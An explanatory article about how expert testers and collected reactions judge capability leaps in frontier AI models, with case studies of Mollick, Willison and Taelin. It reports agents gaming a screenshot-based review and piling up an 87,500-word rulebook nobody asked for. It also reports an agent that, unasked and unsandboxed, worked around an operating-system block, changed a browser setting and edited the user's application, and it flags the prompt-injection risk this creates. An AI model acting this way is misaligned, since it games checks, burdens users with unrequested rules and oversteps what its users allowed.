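# Capability leaps in frontier AI models: what expert users report and what the measurements show

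## New models, early testers and the claim of a leap

When an AI company releases a new model, experienced users publish accounts of what it did for them, and some call it a leap over all earlier models. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, gave Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 a one-paragraph request for a map showing how far a traveller can get from various cities in a given time. The model worked on its own for several hours, looked up more than 2,200 flights along with railway timetables and road speeds, and produced a working interactive map.

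Mollick had tried the same task on many earlier models, and none had come close. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026), from One Useful Thing, he called Fable "a very real leap over every model I have used before". An account like his is a hands-on report, which is a user's published description of what a model did on tasks the user chose. The map is a demonstration, a single output shown as evidence of what a model can do. Both tend to appear within hours of a release, when the public has little other evidence besides the company's own figures.

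### Models, agents and harnesses

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, counts twenty models that have held the lead since OpenAI's GPT-4 lost it in early 2024. All twenty came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. To do anything else, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act. A model in a harness can work as an agent. The model proposes a step, such as a web search or a piece of code to run, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The model uses that result to propose the next step, and this repeats until the model treats the job as finished. For the map, Mollick used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. Fable started several other AI models, mostly cheaper ones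 as far as Mollick could tell, to collect travel times while it wrote the program, and then started more to check the code.

Harnesses also improve, which makes models harder to judge. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future* that the company had improved the model, the harness, and the apps people use them through at the same time. A user who gets a better result after such a release cannot easily tell which of the three produced it.

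Users also choose an effort setting, which controls how much intermediate text a model generates before it answers. Simon Willison, a programmer who co-created the web framework Django, asks new models for the same drawing, a pelican riding a bicycle, written as code. On Claude Fable 5's release day, he ran the request at all five effort levels. The output grew from 1,929 tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill) at the lowest level to 14,430 at the highest, although "high" used fewer tokens than "medium". The price rose from about 10 cents at the lowest level to 72 cents at the highest (Willison, 2026, *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*). So two people who tested Fable 5 may have had the model do very different amounts of work.

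A one-shot result comes from a single prompt, with no later corrections, but writers use the term loosely. Mollick's post includes several small games that Fable built from one initial prompt plus a couple of follow-ups such as "make it better", so the games are not strictly one-shot.

Models are also jagged, meaning that they are expert at some tasks and weak at others that seem similar, so honest testers can disagree about them. "In some tasks, AI is unreliable. In others, it is superhuman," Mollick wrote in 2025, in a passage that Willison quoted. Claire Vo, who hosts the podcast How I AI, had early access to Fable. In *My Honest Review of Claude Fable 5* (2026), she rated it excellent at exhaustive technical investigation and document formatting, but much weaker at one-shot web page design and loosely specified product work. The reviewers at Every, a company that publishes essays and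 sells software and courses, had the same model in the same week. They opened *Vibe Check* (2026) with three projects that Fable had completed from one prompt each, including a web app and a 3D game.

### Who gets a new model early, and on what terms

A fairly small group of people write the reports that others quote. Some are academics, such as Mollick, an associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and co-director of its Generative AI Labs, according to Wharton's staff page. Others are programmers with large followings, such as Willison and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Review teams like Every's have several people test a new model, then publish a verdict on release day.

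Laboratory employees also write about their own products. *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions* (2026), a round-up on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-5.5 in the company's Codex harness "incredible for the full spectrum of computer use". Staff also work under conditions few customers share. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, used an early version of the Mythos and Fable model to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. The job used about $165,000 worth of tokens at list price, but Willison noted that Anthropic's staff do not pay for their tokens.

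The company that makes a model decides who sees it before release and for how long. Mollick wrote that he had had access to GPT-5.5 for "the last few weeks", as quoted in gentic.news's *GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026). Seven people at Every had Fable for about a week. Willison had no early access to Fable and published after roughly five and a half hours with it.

Shortly before it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI invited five developers, including Willison and Vo, to its headquarters. Willison says he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video release, and had to guess which model the event was for. The developers were then paid to spend a couple of hours trying the models in front of a professional camera crew. For a Microsoft preview that September, Willison received a flight, a hotel and some dinners, but no fee.

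We know this because Willison publishes his disclosures. Mollick ends his piece on GPT-5.5 by stating that he takes no money from any AI laboratory and that OpenAI had not seen the text in advance. Every has a different interest, because its Fable review advertised a "Fable 5 Camp" for paying members three days later, and the camp sells better if the model is exciting. Disclosures of payment also leave out the value of early access. A laboratory can drop a harsh reviewer from its next preview, which could hurt a writer whose readers expect a verdict on release day.

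It is hard to say how much this biases the verdicts. Vo had taken part in OpenAI's paid session and had early access from Anthropic, but she still published a mixed review. Willison, who had no early access to Fable, was about as impressed as the people who did. The bias is clearer on the companies' own launch pages. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic published what it called "a selection" of comments from early customers. In *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI quoted an engineer at the chip company NVIDIA who compared losing access to the model to losing a limb. Statisticians call this a selection effect. The companies had a reason to choose favorable comments, so the published ones are not a fair sample of users' opinions.

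Companies also influence which tasks people try. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* (2026) reproduces a message from the Fable launch in which Anthropic, through its developer account, told users to begin with something harder than they would expect earlier versions of Claude to manage. That is sensible advice for finding out what a model can do, but it also steers first impressions towards the kind of task where Anthropic says Fable's lead is largest.

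### The releases that users called leaps

Five releases between November 2025 and November 2026 account for most of the talk.

- November 2025: Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI. Programmers reported that coding agents had become dependable enough for daily work.
- April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.
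- 9 June 2026: Claude Fable 5, the first model of the Mythos class that the general public could use, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Safeguards pass most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. Karpathy called Fable a "step change" of the same order as the November models, in a post that Agentic Up (2026) quoted.
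- 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI welcomed users to "the AGI era", in the words that Fried (2026) took for the headline of her launch report. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.
- November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2. Willison, who was finishing a long backlog of work with it, could not decide whether it was a turning point or one more incremental improvement.

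These entries are based on different kinds of testimony. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic's chosen partners could test Mythos Preview, so for two months the public knew it mainly through the company's account. Fable had been open to the public for only three days when Anthropic suspended it on 12 June to comply with American export controls. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

OpenAI itself made the boldest claims about Astra. It said the model surpassed Anthropic's best and meaningfully approximated AGI, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. However, the company did not officially call it AGI. Brockman said he personally thought "we're there", as Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

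Users also disagree about what counts as a leap. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) counts Astra among the models that reached the level Fable had set, not as a turning point of its own. His three turning points are November 2025, Fable, and the improvement in 3D modelling and game design in September and October. He credits much of that improvement to Claude Opus 5.5, which most people leave off their lists of leaps.

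It is also hard to date a leap. In a comment Willison quoted in February 2026, Karpathy placed the change in coding agents in December 2025, although the models had come out in November. Willison's explanation is that many programmers first tried them properly over the holidays. Willison (2026) also writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that the supposedly best model changed five times that November, "depending mostly on vibes".

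### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Expert exploration of new models appeared as formal research before it became a newsletter genre. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 154-page paper about an early version of GPT-4. They tested the model on a wide range of tasks and concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early form of AGI. Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, told the New York Times that he was sceptical at first, then felt frustration, annoyance and "maybe even fear".

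Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the paper as an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into P.R. pitches", a remark that PYMNTS repeated in *Microsoft's 'General Artificial Intelligence' Claims Spark Debate* (2023). Microsoft had an obvious conflict of interest as OpenAI's partner and investor. Columbia Engineering, in *What's AGI and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical*, objected that the central term, AGI, had no concrete definition. That objection applies equally to the launch of Astra three years later.

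The most important objection to hands-on reports concerns their method. A reviewer on LessWrong, in *Microsoft Research Paper Claims Sparks of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), wrote that the method seemed largely to be "look at all these tasks GPT-4 did well on". The reviewer also doubted the choice of tasks. One of the first was to prove, in rhyming verse, that there are infinitely many primes. The proof is ancient and must have appeared many times in GPT-4's training text. Only the rhymes were new, and producing them does not by itself show general intelligence.

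Bubeck's team had privileged access to a version that readers could not rerun, but now anyone who pays can repeat Willison's pelican test within hours of a release. Testers also compare models more deliberately. For GPT-5.5, Mollick asked a series of models going back to OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 for a 3D simulation of a harbour town evolving over about 6,000 years. He gave them all the same prompt and put every answer in a public gallery. He also remarked that quick demonstrations were getting harder to find because tasks that used to trip models up, such as counting the letters in a word, had become trivial.

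The largest change is that testers now judge much larger pieces of work. In 2023 a tester read a reply in a chat window. Willison (2026) noted that by July 2026 Mollick's guide to AI tools was mostly about systems that do "many hours of real human work in one go". Testers' reading speed has not kept up. When Fable spent nine and a half hours building a research program for Mollick, he checked the result for about an hour, found some errors and omissions, and said there were probably bugs he had missed.

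### What "leap" can mean

People who write that a model is a leap may be making any of three claims, often without saying which.

One claim is that the model can do something new. Mollick's map is an example, and a single real success is strong evidence for such a claim. It is harder to show that earlier models could not do the same. That requires a fair attempt by the comparison model (the earlier or rival model against which a user judges the new one), with an equally good harness, the same instructions and a generous effort setting. If the older model had worse tools, some of the apparent leap is due to the tools.

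Other claims are about reliability. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), Willison describes the November 2025 models as incremental improvements that nonetheless crossed "an invisible line". He argues that, paired with their harnesses, they went from often making mistakes to being dependable enough for everyday use. A modest gain can feel like a jump when a job has many steps. If a job takes ten steps and one uncorrected error ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 35% of such jobs (0.9¹⁰), while an agent at 99% finishes about 90%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so these figures only illustrate the effect. A demonstration shows one attempt, so judging a claim like this requires the success rate, the share of attempts at a defined task that succeed.

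The most ambitious claim is that progress has sped up. In April 2026 Mollick wrote that capability gains "appear to be accelerating" and that the leaps were growing with each release cycle. By October, looking at measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, he found the gains "startlingly regular". The two remarks are compatible. If the length of task that models can handle doubles at a constant rate, from one hour to two, then four, then eight, each step adds more hours than the one before it, and a user will feel the leaps getting bigger even though the doubling time has not changed. Acceleration in the stronger sense would mean that the doublings come closer together. Showing that requires measuring several dated releases on the same scale, so one user's impression of the newest model is not enough.

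## What individual testers asked for and what they got

Most people who praise a new model give little more than a verdict. A few testers publish the prompt, the result and the corrections they made, and occasionally the full log of the session. The fullest accounts of the Fable models come from Mollick, Willison and Victor Taelin, a programmer who develops the language Bend. Their tasks fall roughly into research, planning, creative work and programming.

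### The travel-time map

Mollick's map was mostly a research job. The first map of this kind, called an isochrone map, dates from 1881 and showed journeys from London. In a request he printed in One Useful Thing, Mollick asked for a "fully researched and beautiful" version with a choice of starting cities. The map had to count flights, the trip to and from the airport, trains, driving and walking. The data had to be real but not necessarily live. Fable suggested drawing the map in the style of the 1881 original, and Mollick agreed and left it to work.

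Besides the 2,200 flights, Fable's helper agents collected train timetables, including those for the French TGV and the Japanese Shinkansen, and took road speeds for each country from academic papers. Fable kept notes on its progress.

The map worked, but Mollick noticed that it had only estimates for many remote places, including Greenland. He told Fable to "actually get travel times to remote airports and locations". This time Fable set up opposing groups of agents, which did the research and tested one another's results. For Pitcairn Island, in the Pacific, they found the frequency of sailings, and for Grise Fiord, in the Canadian Arctic, they found a route from Ottawa. Mollick asked for a few more changes, such as other ways of displaying the data, and published the result with its methods and sources listed underneath.

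He describes no check of individual journeys against timetables, but within hours, readers discussing the One Useful Thing post on the forum Hacker News were checking the map against places they knew. One reported that it showed road access to most of north-western Canada, where Google Maps has hardly any roads. Another found flights in their own region that had never existed, so old data could not explain them. The same reader noticed that routes went through a series of local airports when a detour through a major hub would have been faster, and that the map put immigration at the last airport, although travellers clear it at the first one they reach in a country. A third reader thought the map went beyond the human-made ones they could find.

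These readers are anonymous, and the one who complained about flights did not say which ones, but anyone can look up the Canadian roads. If the complaints are right, Fable did not fully meet the condition that the data be real. Mollick's post is good evidence that Fable can build a working, attractive map of this kind with very little help, but much weaker evidence that the travel times are correct.

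Mollick pointed out that the map depended on hundreds of small decisions, which Fable made without showing him its reasons or giving him a say. The session log would have been too long to follow. The complaint about immigration concerns one of these decisions. The map allowed an hour for it, which is too short for some connections, but a user who never sees that figure has no reason to question it.

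### Why a repeated test counts for more

Mollick had set the map task for many models before Fable, and says that none did "an even halfway useful job". Without those earlier attempts, nobody could tell whether the previous model would have managed it too. He also chose the task before he knew how Fable would do, so he cannot have picked it because Fable was good at it.

Mollick's comparison is weaker because he does not name the models that failed, show their maps or say what harness they ran in. Better tools may explain part of the difference. The harness matters a good deal to some users. In *Fable is very good*, Sloan (2026) admired the model inside Claude Code but was not sure that the web chatbot felt any different from earlier versions.

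Reused tests also become less useful as models improve. Taelin keeps a set of "pet prompts" for new models: puzzles in the lambda calculus (a minimal mathematical language for describing computation), questions about bugs, and small apps to build in one go. Fable solved all of them in his first hour with it, so he could not use them to judge how much better it was than a model that solved nearly all of them. He had to test it on his own unfinished work instead.

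In 2022, Willison tweeted a concept for a game about a raccoon heist, written by OpenAI's GPT-3, with pictures from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. On the tweet's fourth anniversary, he asked Fable 5 to build the whole game from it. Willison (2026), in *43 posts tagged "claude-mythos-fable"*, wrote that the model "did a pretty good job". The task is an unusual substitute for a repeated test, since he cannot have designed it in 2022 to suit a model from 2026. But he had no record of earlier models failing at it, so the result shows little about when models first became able to build such a game.

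### Research

Mollick has also asked several models to write an original academic paper. GPT-5.5 wrote one in April 2026, and Mollick gave it comments from GPT-5.5 Pro. According to a summary of his One Useful Thing post, he would have been happy with the result from a second-year doctoral student. The literature and statistics were real and the methods were sophisticated, but the hypothesis was "not that interesting", and the paper had the usual trouble showing cause and effect. In June, he judged a paper by Fable 5 to be the most sophisticated social science paper he had seen from an AI. It took one prompt and one piece of feedback.

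In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) recounts that in November he had Fable 5.2 look for an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship research, his own field. According to a Chinese retelling of that post, 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), Mollick thought on a first reading that the resulting paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, but it was 182 pages long. Fable responded to each criticism with another round of analysis and never cut anything.

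So the papers seem to have improved between April and November, from about the level Mollick hopes for in a second-year student to somewhat above it. The trend is plausible, but Mollick alone judged all three papers, and he knew which model had written each one. The papers also covered different topics and received different amounts of feedback. At least one reader, a commenter on Hacker News, disagreed with him about the June paper. After reading the first few paragraphs, the commenter quoted a dense sentence about founders' beliefs and said that people do not generally put data into words that way. A referee who did not know that an AI had written the paper would be a better judge than either of them.

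Mollick's most ambitious June project, the program that took Fable nine and a half hours, was a tool for research like his own. Researchers often need to sort messy answers into categories, for instance by how innovative an idea is. They have several people rate each answer and check statistically how well the ratings agree. AI models might do the rating more cheaply, but calibrating their judgement against people's is difficult and expensive. Mollick had Fable write a 19-page design for software to solve this problem, then build it. The program, which Fable named Concord, accepts several datasets, calibrates the human and AI ratings, and analyses the results.

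Some of the errors Mollick found in his hour of checking came from the design he had asked for. In the full One Useful Thing post, he expected a software engineer to fix the bugs he had missed, an assumption that a commenter on Hacker News called dangerous. Mollick published the code, so others can test it. The obvious test is to run Concord on a dataset whose human ratings researchers already trust and see whether it reaches the same conclusions. Concord is an impressive amount of software, but Mollick doesn't mention running such a test, and without one its accuracy is unknown.

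In his September example, the model handled uncertainty better. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, describes asking Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the Milan library of the Italian novelist Umberto Eco, who owned tens of thousands of books. The model could not find a floor plan, so it used a dozen videos, photographs of each bookcase and two library catalogues. It read the spines in the videos frame by frame, inferred the layout of the rooms, and placed about 5,000 identified books among 27,000 shelf slots. It labelled every book "certain", "guess" or "unknown", and used fog to mark the bookcases that no camera had reached.

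Someone who knows the library could take a sample of the books marked "certain" and count how many are in the right place, but nobody seems to have done so yet. Readers can at least use the labels to see which placements to doubt, whereas the commenter who questioned the Canadian roads on the travel map had to compare it with Google Maps.

### Planning and management

In November Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service for people who sell equipment to local governments. The service would tell them which park and water projects were being funded or designed, before the projects went out to bid. To produce the first issues, Fable read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. It also compiled files on what cities already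 owned, its age and what they had paid for it, and drew up a marketing plan and prices.

Fable then began to schedule the tasks that would build the business, and asked whether it could send public-records requests to local governments. Mollick stopped it and asked for a demonstration version instead. He worried that the business would charge customers for something poor. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet, and he did not know how Fable would handle sales and marketing.

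Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and often judges business plans, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of his MBA students at the end of a semester. That comparison is meaningful, but it covers only the plan. A plausible, well-researched plan can still fail because nobody wants the product, and no customer had the chance to buy this product. Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success, but Mollick gives no reason to think its estimates are reliable. He concluded that if AGI means running a business consistently without help, "we are likely not there yet". He added that he would also question a human who made the same promise.

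Another of Mollick's November projects ran long enough for problems to appear. As 新智元 retells it, he had Fable 5.2 create 3D worlds drawn entirely with code, such as a valley of denim with a mile-long zip opening through it. His prompt named three kinds of workers: artists, programmers and reviewers. Fable produced 328 worlds in the first two days. The worlds varied in quality, and the teams of agents did not know what the others were doing. Three teams separately built a cyclone of animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks.

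Mollick told Fable to stop building new worlds and polish the existing ones. A few days later he found that it was adding only about ten new worlds a day, down from hundreds, and sent agents to find out why. They discovered a bureaucracy:

- The agents had turned "polish" into an exam. A new version of a world had to beat the old one in 12 test screenshots, with a panel of AI judges voting blind.
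- The teams soon learned to fix whatever appeared in the 12 screenshots. The lead agent noticed, banned the practice and made the reviews stricter.
- By the next morning there was a rulebook with 84 sections, which Mollick had not requested. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and 87,500 words, because every new problem led to a new rule and no rule was ever dropped.
- Each new world now needed approval for its idea, a review by three AI judges and a check of its code against the whole rulebook. This took almost a day.

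To fix this, Mollick had Fable assemble another team to review the process, as outside consultants would. The team's findings were too long and dense for him to read closely, but output went back above 30 worlds a day and most of the quality checks stayed. The total eventually passed 450 worlds.

This is one of the most informative accounts of the year because it covers a failure in detail. The agents caught some problems, including the teams' gaming of the screenshots, but missed that the whole process had become absurd. Mollick accepts part of the blame for his vague instruction, and he often could not tell whether the agents or his management of them was at fault. A better prompt might well have prevented the failure. But he gave the instruction only once, so nobody knows whether Fable usually reacts to the word "polish" this way or whether he was unlucky.

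### Creative work

Fable 5.2 did best on tasks where the result is easy to see. For the launch, Mollick asked it for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. It made a video with a twist ending, using only code, from that single prompt. He judged the video to be as good as what a human expert could make using only code.

He also owns a Codex Micro, a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, and asked Fable to turn it into a games console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and worked out how to set the colour of each key and read the knob and joystick. It then wrote six games, including the memory game Simon and one about cracking a safe with the knob, and all of this worked on the first try.

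Mollick could play the games, so Fable 5.2 almost certainly solved the technical problem, and the lack of instructions makes it unlikely that it copied a solution. He does not report giving the keyboard to an older model, so it is unclear whether Fable 5.2 was the first model that could do this.

Mollick's most revealing creative test was a course on poetry. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a class at the University of Michigan called "Fate and the Individual in European Literature", which required students to read 6,000 pages and memorize long poems. Students called the final exam "impossible and inhumane". Mollick asked Fable to recreate the class so that it taught people about poetry but was fun rather than punishing.

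Mollick called Fable's first version, a fifteen-week course website with tests, "accurate and joyless" and a brutal slog, and asked for something beautiful. The next version was a children's game in which the user had to ring bells, so he gave more feedback. The scholarship also had a problem. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Fable wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about the poems.

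The finished site covers all 35 major works on Auden's list, what he wrote on the blackboard, and the records he played. It annotates the poems with Auden's published remarks. Critic agents reviewed every word, and fact-checking agents compared the claims with the sources. Mollick then checked the site himself and with other advanced AI models and found no major errors. He thinks the project would have taken people months.

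Mollick checked the site more thoroughly than the map, although the other AI models may miss some of the same errors as Fable. The first version was also accurate, but it was dull. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it found none of them itself, so someone who saw only the finished site would credit Fable with judgement that came from Mollick.

GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern in September. Mollick gave it his forthcoming book and asked for a trailer from an AI's point of view. According to Mollick, it wrote a script, built an animated scene in the 3D program Blender, worked out how to generate voices, music and sound effects, and delivered the film in 45 minutes. He had not known that Astra could operate Blender. He rejected its first joke and found the film more ominous than his book. Astra also made a second trailer in the style of an action film,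 using a Blender animation as the storyboard and running a video generator through his browser. He also had it turn Zork, a text adventure from 1977, into a 3D game. He acknowledged "plenty of flaws" in these projects, and wrote that he knew Zork, Eco and his own book well enough to see where the AI went wrong.

Testers can also judge a model's output more generously than their readers do. Mollick described one of Fable's June games as a version of Snake in which the snake is self-aware and "crazy things happen". A commenter on Hacker News played it for a minute or two and saw the 1980s game with some funny messages at the bottom of the screen. The commenter may have stopped too early to see more. But when a demonstration's appeal depends on whether it is fun, the opinion of the person who commissioned it should not count for much.

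Utkarsh Dwivedi, Lennart Meincke, Lilach Mollick and Ethan Mollick spent six months building games with successive models for *Pre-Obsoleted Report 1* (2026), a report from Ethan Mollick's laboratory, Wharton Generative AI Labs. Early in 2026, models asked to "make a game" produced broken 3D shapes and stretched textures, failed to keep track of which tools they had, and ticked off every feature on a list while the game remained frustrating to play. The team therefore wrote sets of instructions for narrow jobs. For a barrel, for example, one set covered modelling the shape, another flattening its surface into a 2D pattern, and a third painting the pattern.

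Within months, newer models and software updates had caught up with much of this work. The models were slowest to improve at knowing what to build and whether it was fun, and they remained weak there, although the team thinks this is changing too. The project had no fixed prompt or score, and the tools changed along with the models. But the team watched many attempts fail, which makes its account of what improved more trustworthy than a gallery of finished games.

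### Programming

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* reproduces Taelin's report on Fable 5 from the launch as an example of a programmer asking "how is this even possible". Taelin had been working on HVM5, a program that runs other programs by rewriting a network of small connected nodes, and wanted to make it faster.

He had already run 32 GPT-5 agents for about 20 hours each, which made the program up to twice as fast but doubled the file size and made the code much worse. He then simplified the program and left Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic's previous model) and GPT-5.5 to work on it for eight hours. Opus sped it up by 6% to 34% on most of his speed tests. GPT-5.5 sped it up more but left a file he could not use. Fable worked for two hours and sped it up by 1,770% on one test, at least 100% on four others, and 22% on average.

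Fable's reported average gain of 22% matters as much as its largest gain. Its five best results add up to at least 2,170 percentage points, so 22% could be a plain average only if Taelin ran roughly a hundred tests, even assuming Fable changed nothing on the rest. He does not say how many tests he ran or how he averaged them, and the 22% may describe only the tests outside the top five. Either way, it is within the range Opus had already reached on most tests. Fable's advantage, which Taelin described as "by one order of magnitude", comes from a few cases in which it found something the other models had missed. It is also unclear whether Fable started from the version Opus had improved. If it did, its gains would be on top of Opus's.

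The discovery sounds real. Taelin first suspected that Fable had cheated by tailoring the program to the tests, so he read its explanation, which said that HVM5 was wasting time cleaning up branches of a calculation that it would never use. Taelin had already fixed this for one kind of branch, and Fable extended the fix to another. He found this credible, but when he wrote the post he did not yet know whether the new code was correct, and he warned that this kind of change is very easy to get wrong.

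Just as he was about to check, Fable told him that it had found a serious bug in his code. He had used the same bit to mean different things on two types of node, and when the two types met, the program could misread the bit and corrupt the calculation. Taelin had not asked Fable to look for bugs, and he thought this one would have taken him hours or days to fix if he had ever come across it. The bug may be better evidence of Fable's ability than the speedup, because Taelin wrote the code and could see for himself that the two meanings clashed, while the value of the speedup depended on an audit he had not done.

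Willison's best-known test was much smaller. He noticed a scrollbar that should not have been there in a web application he was developing, gave Fable a screenshot, and told it in one line to look for the cause in the other software that his application depends on. Then he walked away from his computer. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, pieced together what happened next:

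1. Fable started a local copy of the application and tried to reproduce the fault in three automated browsers, without success.
2. It worked out that he normally used Safari, built a test page, and opened it in his real browsers. When macOS blocked one way of controlling the windows, it wrote a short program to find the right window and take a picture of it.
3. The scrollbar appeared only in a box that opens with a keyboard shortcut, and Fable could not press keys. It edited the application so that the page would trigger the shortcut by itself 1.2 seconds after loading.
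4. It needed measurements from inside the page, so it wrote a small web server and made the page send them there.
5. One of Anthropic's safeguards then switched the session to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus could read everything Fable had done, carried on with the same tricks, and soon found and tested the fix.

The fix was two lines long. Willison published the full log of the session and its cost, about $12.11 at list prices, though his monthly subscription covered it. This makes his report easier to examine than any of Mollick's. The report also shows that Fable did not finish the job. In his closing list, Willison credits Fable with confirming the fix, but by his own account Opus did that. He did not test whether Opus could have solved the problem from the start, perhaps by a duller and cheaper route.

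He had mixed feelings about this ingenuity. Without being asked, Fable had opened windows on his computer, changed a browser setting (which it later restored) and edited his application. He was running Fable without a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. He wrote that if someone had hidden malicious instructions in the code it was reading, the same persistence could have done a terrifying amount of damage.

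Fable's persistence has also been useful to Willison, within limits. When he asked it to test software for running untrusted code safely, the software would not start in Fable's environment, so Fable wrote itself a "Plan B" and ran the tests on GitHub's servers. He was more cautious about a tool he had Fable build to explain how the SQLite database carries out a query, and warned his readers that he did not know enough about the subject to verify the output.

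### Attempts, costs and the AI's own records

Mollick says that the video and the keyboard games worked the first time, but he does not say how many other tasks he tried for either Fable post and left out. One reason he gave in June for his choices was that many of the most impressive results would interest only a small part of his readership. He therefore selected partly for entertainment, so the published examples may not be Fable's best. They are not a random sample either, because failures are dull to read about unless they are funny, as the rulebook was.

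Few readers can afford to rerun the tests. Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus. Mollick doesn't say what the map or Concord cost. He says only that using Fable in production would cost "a lot", though the model might reduce the cost by passing work to cheaper models. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the November results convincing but could not afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time. He accepted the results "assuming Mollick's honesty", which he thought was a fair assumption. It probably is, but an honest tester can still get lucky or miss an error.

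Testers are also starting to rely on AI to tell them what the AI did. Claude estimated that the 3D worlds took about 25,000 agent tasks. Agents investigated why the other agents had slowed down. Willison had Opus write a report on the tricks used in his session, and he found the report invaluable for reconstructing the session. In June, One Useful Thing compared the user of a Mythos-class model to a patron, who describes what he wants, pays, and judges the result: "I no longer steer; I commission." Mollick suspects that more capable models will leave people with less to do and less to see. If he is right, future hands-on reports will describe larger projects and contain less that the tester saw first-hand.

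## Collected reactions and how users test models informally

A single tester may be lucky, biased or working on an unusual problem, so it helps to compare many accounts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, publishes a long collection of reactions after each major release. His collection on Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, reproduces Taelin's account and quotes several dozen other people, most in only a sentence or two.

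### How Mowshowitz collects reactions

Mowshowitz draws mostly on social media posts and replies from his readers. He sorts them by how impressed the writers were and adds his own comments. More than thirty people appear under the heading "Other People Are Impressed", ten under "Less Impressed Assessments" and two under "Actively Negative Assessments".

These numbers come from people who chose to post, so they can't be read as a poll. Someone who noticed nothing new has little reason to post. Mowshowitz's readers are also unusually fond of Claude, as he has warned them, and many are programmers or AI researchers. He doesn't say how many reactions he left out. He also has a view of his own. When a user called Siméon wrote that he had not felt so large a gap in general intelligence since GPT-4 came out, Mowshowitz agreed and called the jump "impossible to miss". He thought the harshest verdict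 was "badly misguided", but included it to show the range of opinion.

The timing also affects how to read these reactions, because Mowshowitz published while Fable was suspended and many of his readers missed having it. Most had used it for no more than three days, which is too short to find bugs that take weeks to appear. The collection is most useful for the reasons people gave, which often explain their disagreements.

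### The verdicts

Karpathy's "step change" referred to how the model felt to use, beyond its benchmark scores. He thought Fable was at its best in long sessions on very difficult problems. He wrote that he had never been so tempted to stop looking at the code, though he told readers not to do that with production software.

Mowshowitz includes this verdict without mentioning that Karpathy was praising his new employer's product. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported on 19 May, three weeks before the release, that he was about to start work on the training runs that give Claude its core knowledge. He may still be right, and he did criticize the safeguards as a little "trigger happy", but his verdict belongs with those of Anthropic's staff.

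Praise from people who usually prefer other companies is more persuasive. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator who by Mowshowitz's account does not praise Anthropic lightly, called the release "a show of force". Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models are listed here from smallest to largest. Teortaxes thought the gap between Fable and Opus was closer to the gap between Opus and Haiku than to the gap between Opus and Sonnet.

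A few of the enthusiasts could compare Fable with earlier models on the same work. Zachariah Schwab had been trying to speed up a file of assembly code, whose instructions are close to the processor's own, and had probably asked ChatGPT to review it more than fifteen times. Fable suggested two changes that seemed stupid to him but cut the code's processor cycles by 20%. Kendric Tonn gives each new model the drafts of his novels, which nobody has discussed on the internet, so a model cannot have picked up an interpretation in training. Earlier models kept misreading the same things, and Fable got them right.

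Matt Parlmer, by contrast, spent his first workday with Fable on hard software engineering problems and called it "an incremental step forward". He wrote that it was noticeably better, but "not eye poppingly so", and a significant step backward in steerability, meaning how easily a user can direct the model. The testing site Arena.ai also found Fable harder to steer, although it ranked the model first on its Agent Arena leaderboard, with a record lead in confirmed task successes and in users' praise relative to complaints.

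A user called Arthur saw little difference between Fable and Opus, except that Fable was less neurotic. David Manheim, who has his own benchmark for visual reasoning, found Fable at most marginally better than Opus. It planned far better and kept trying for much longer, but this could not make up for its poor vision. Hasan Can ranked Fable below both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 for programming with agents, and accused Anthropic of tuning the model for benchmarks.

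### Why competent users disagreed

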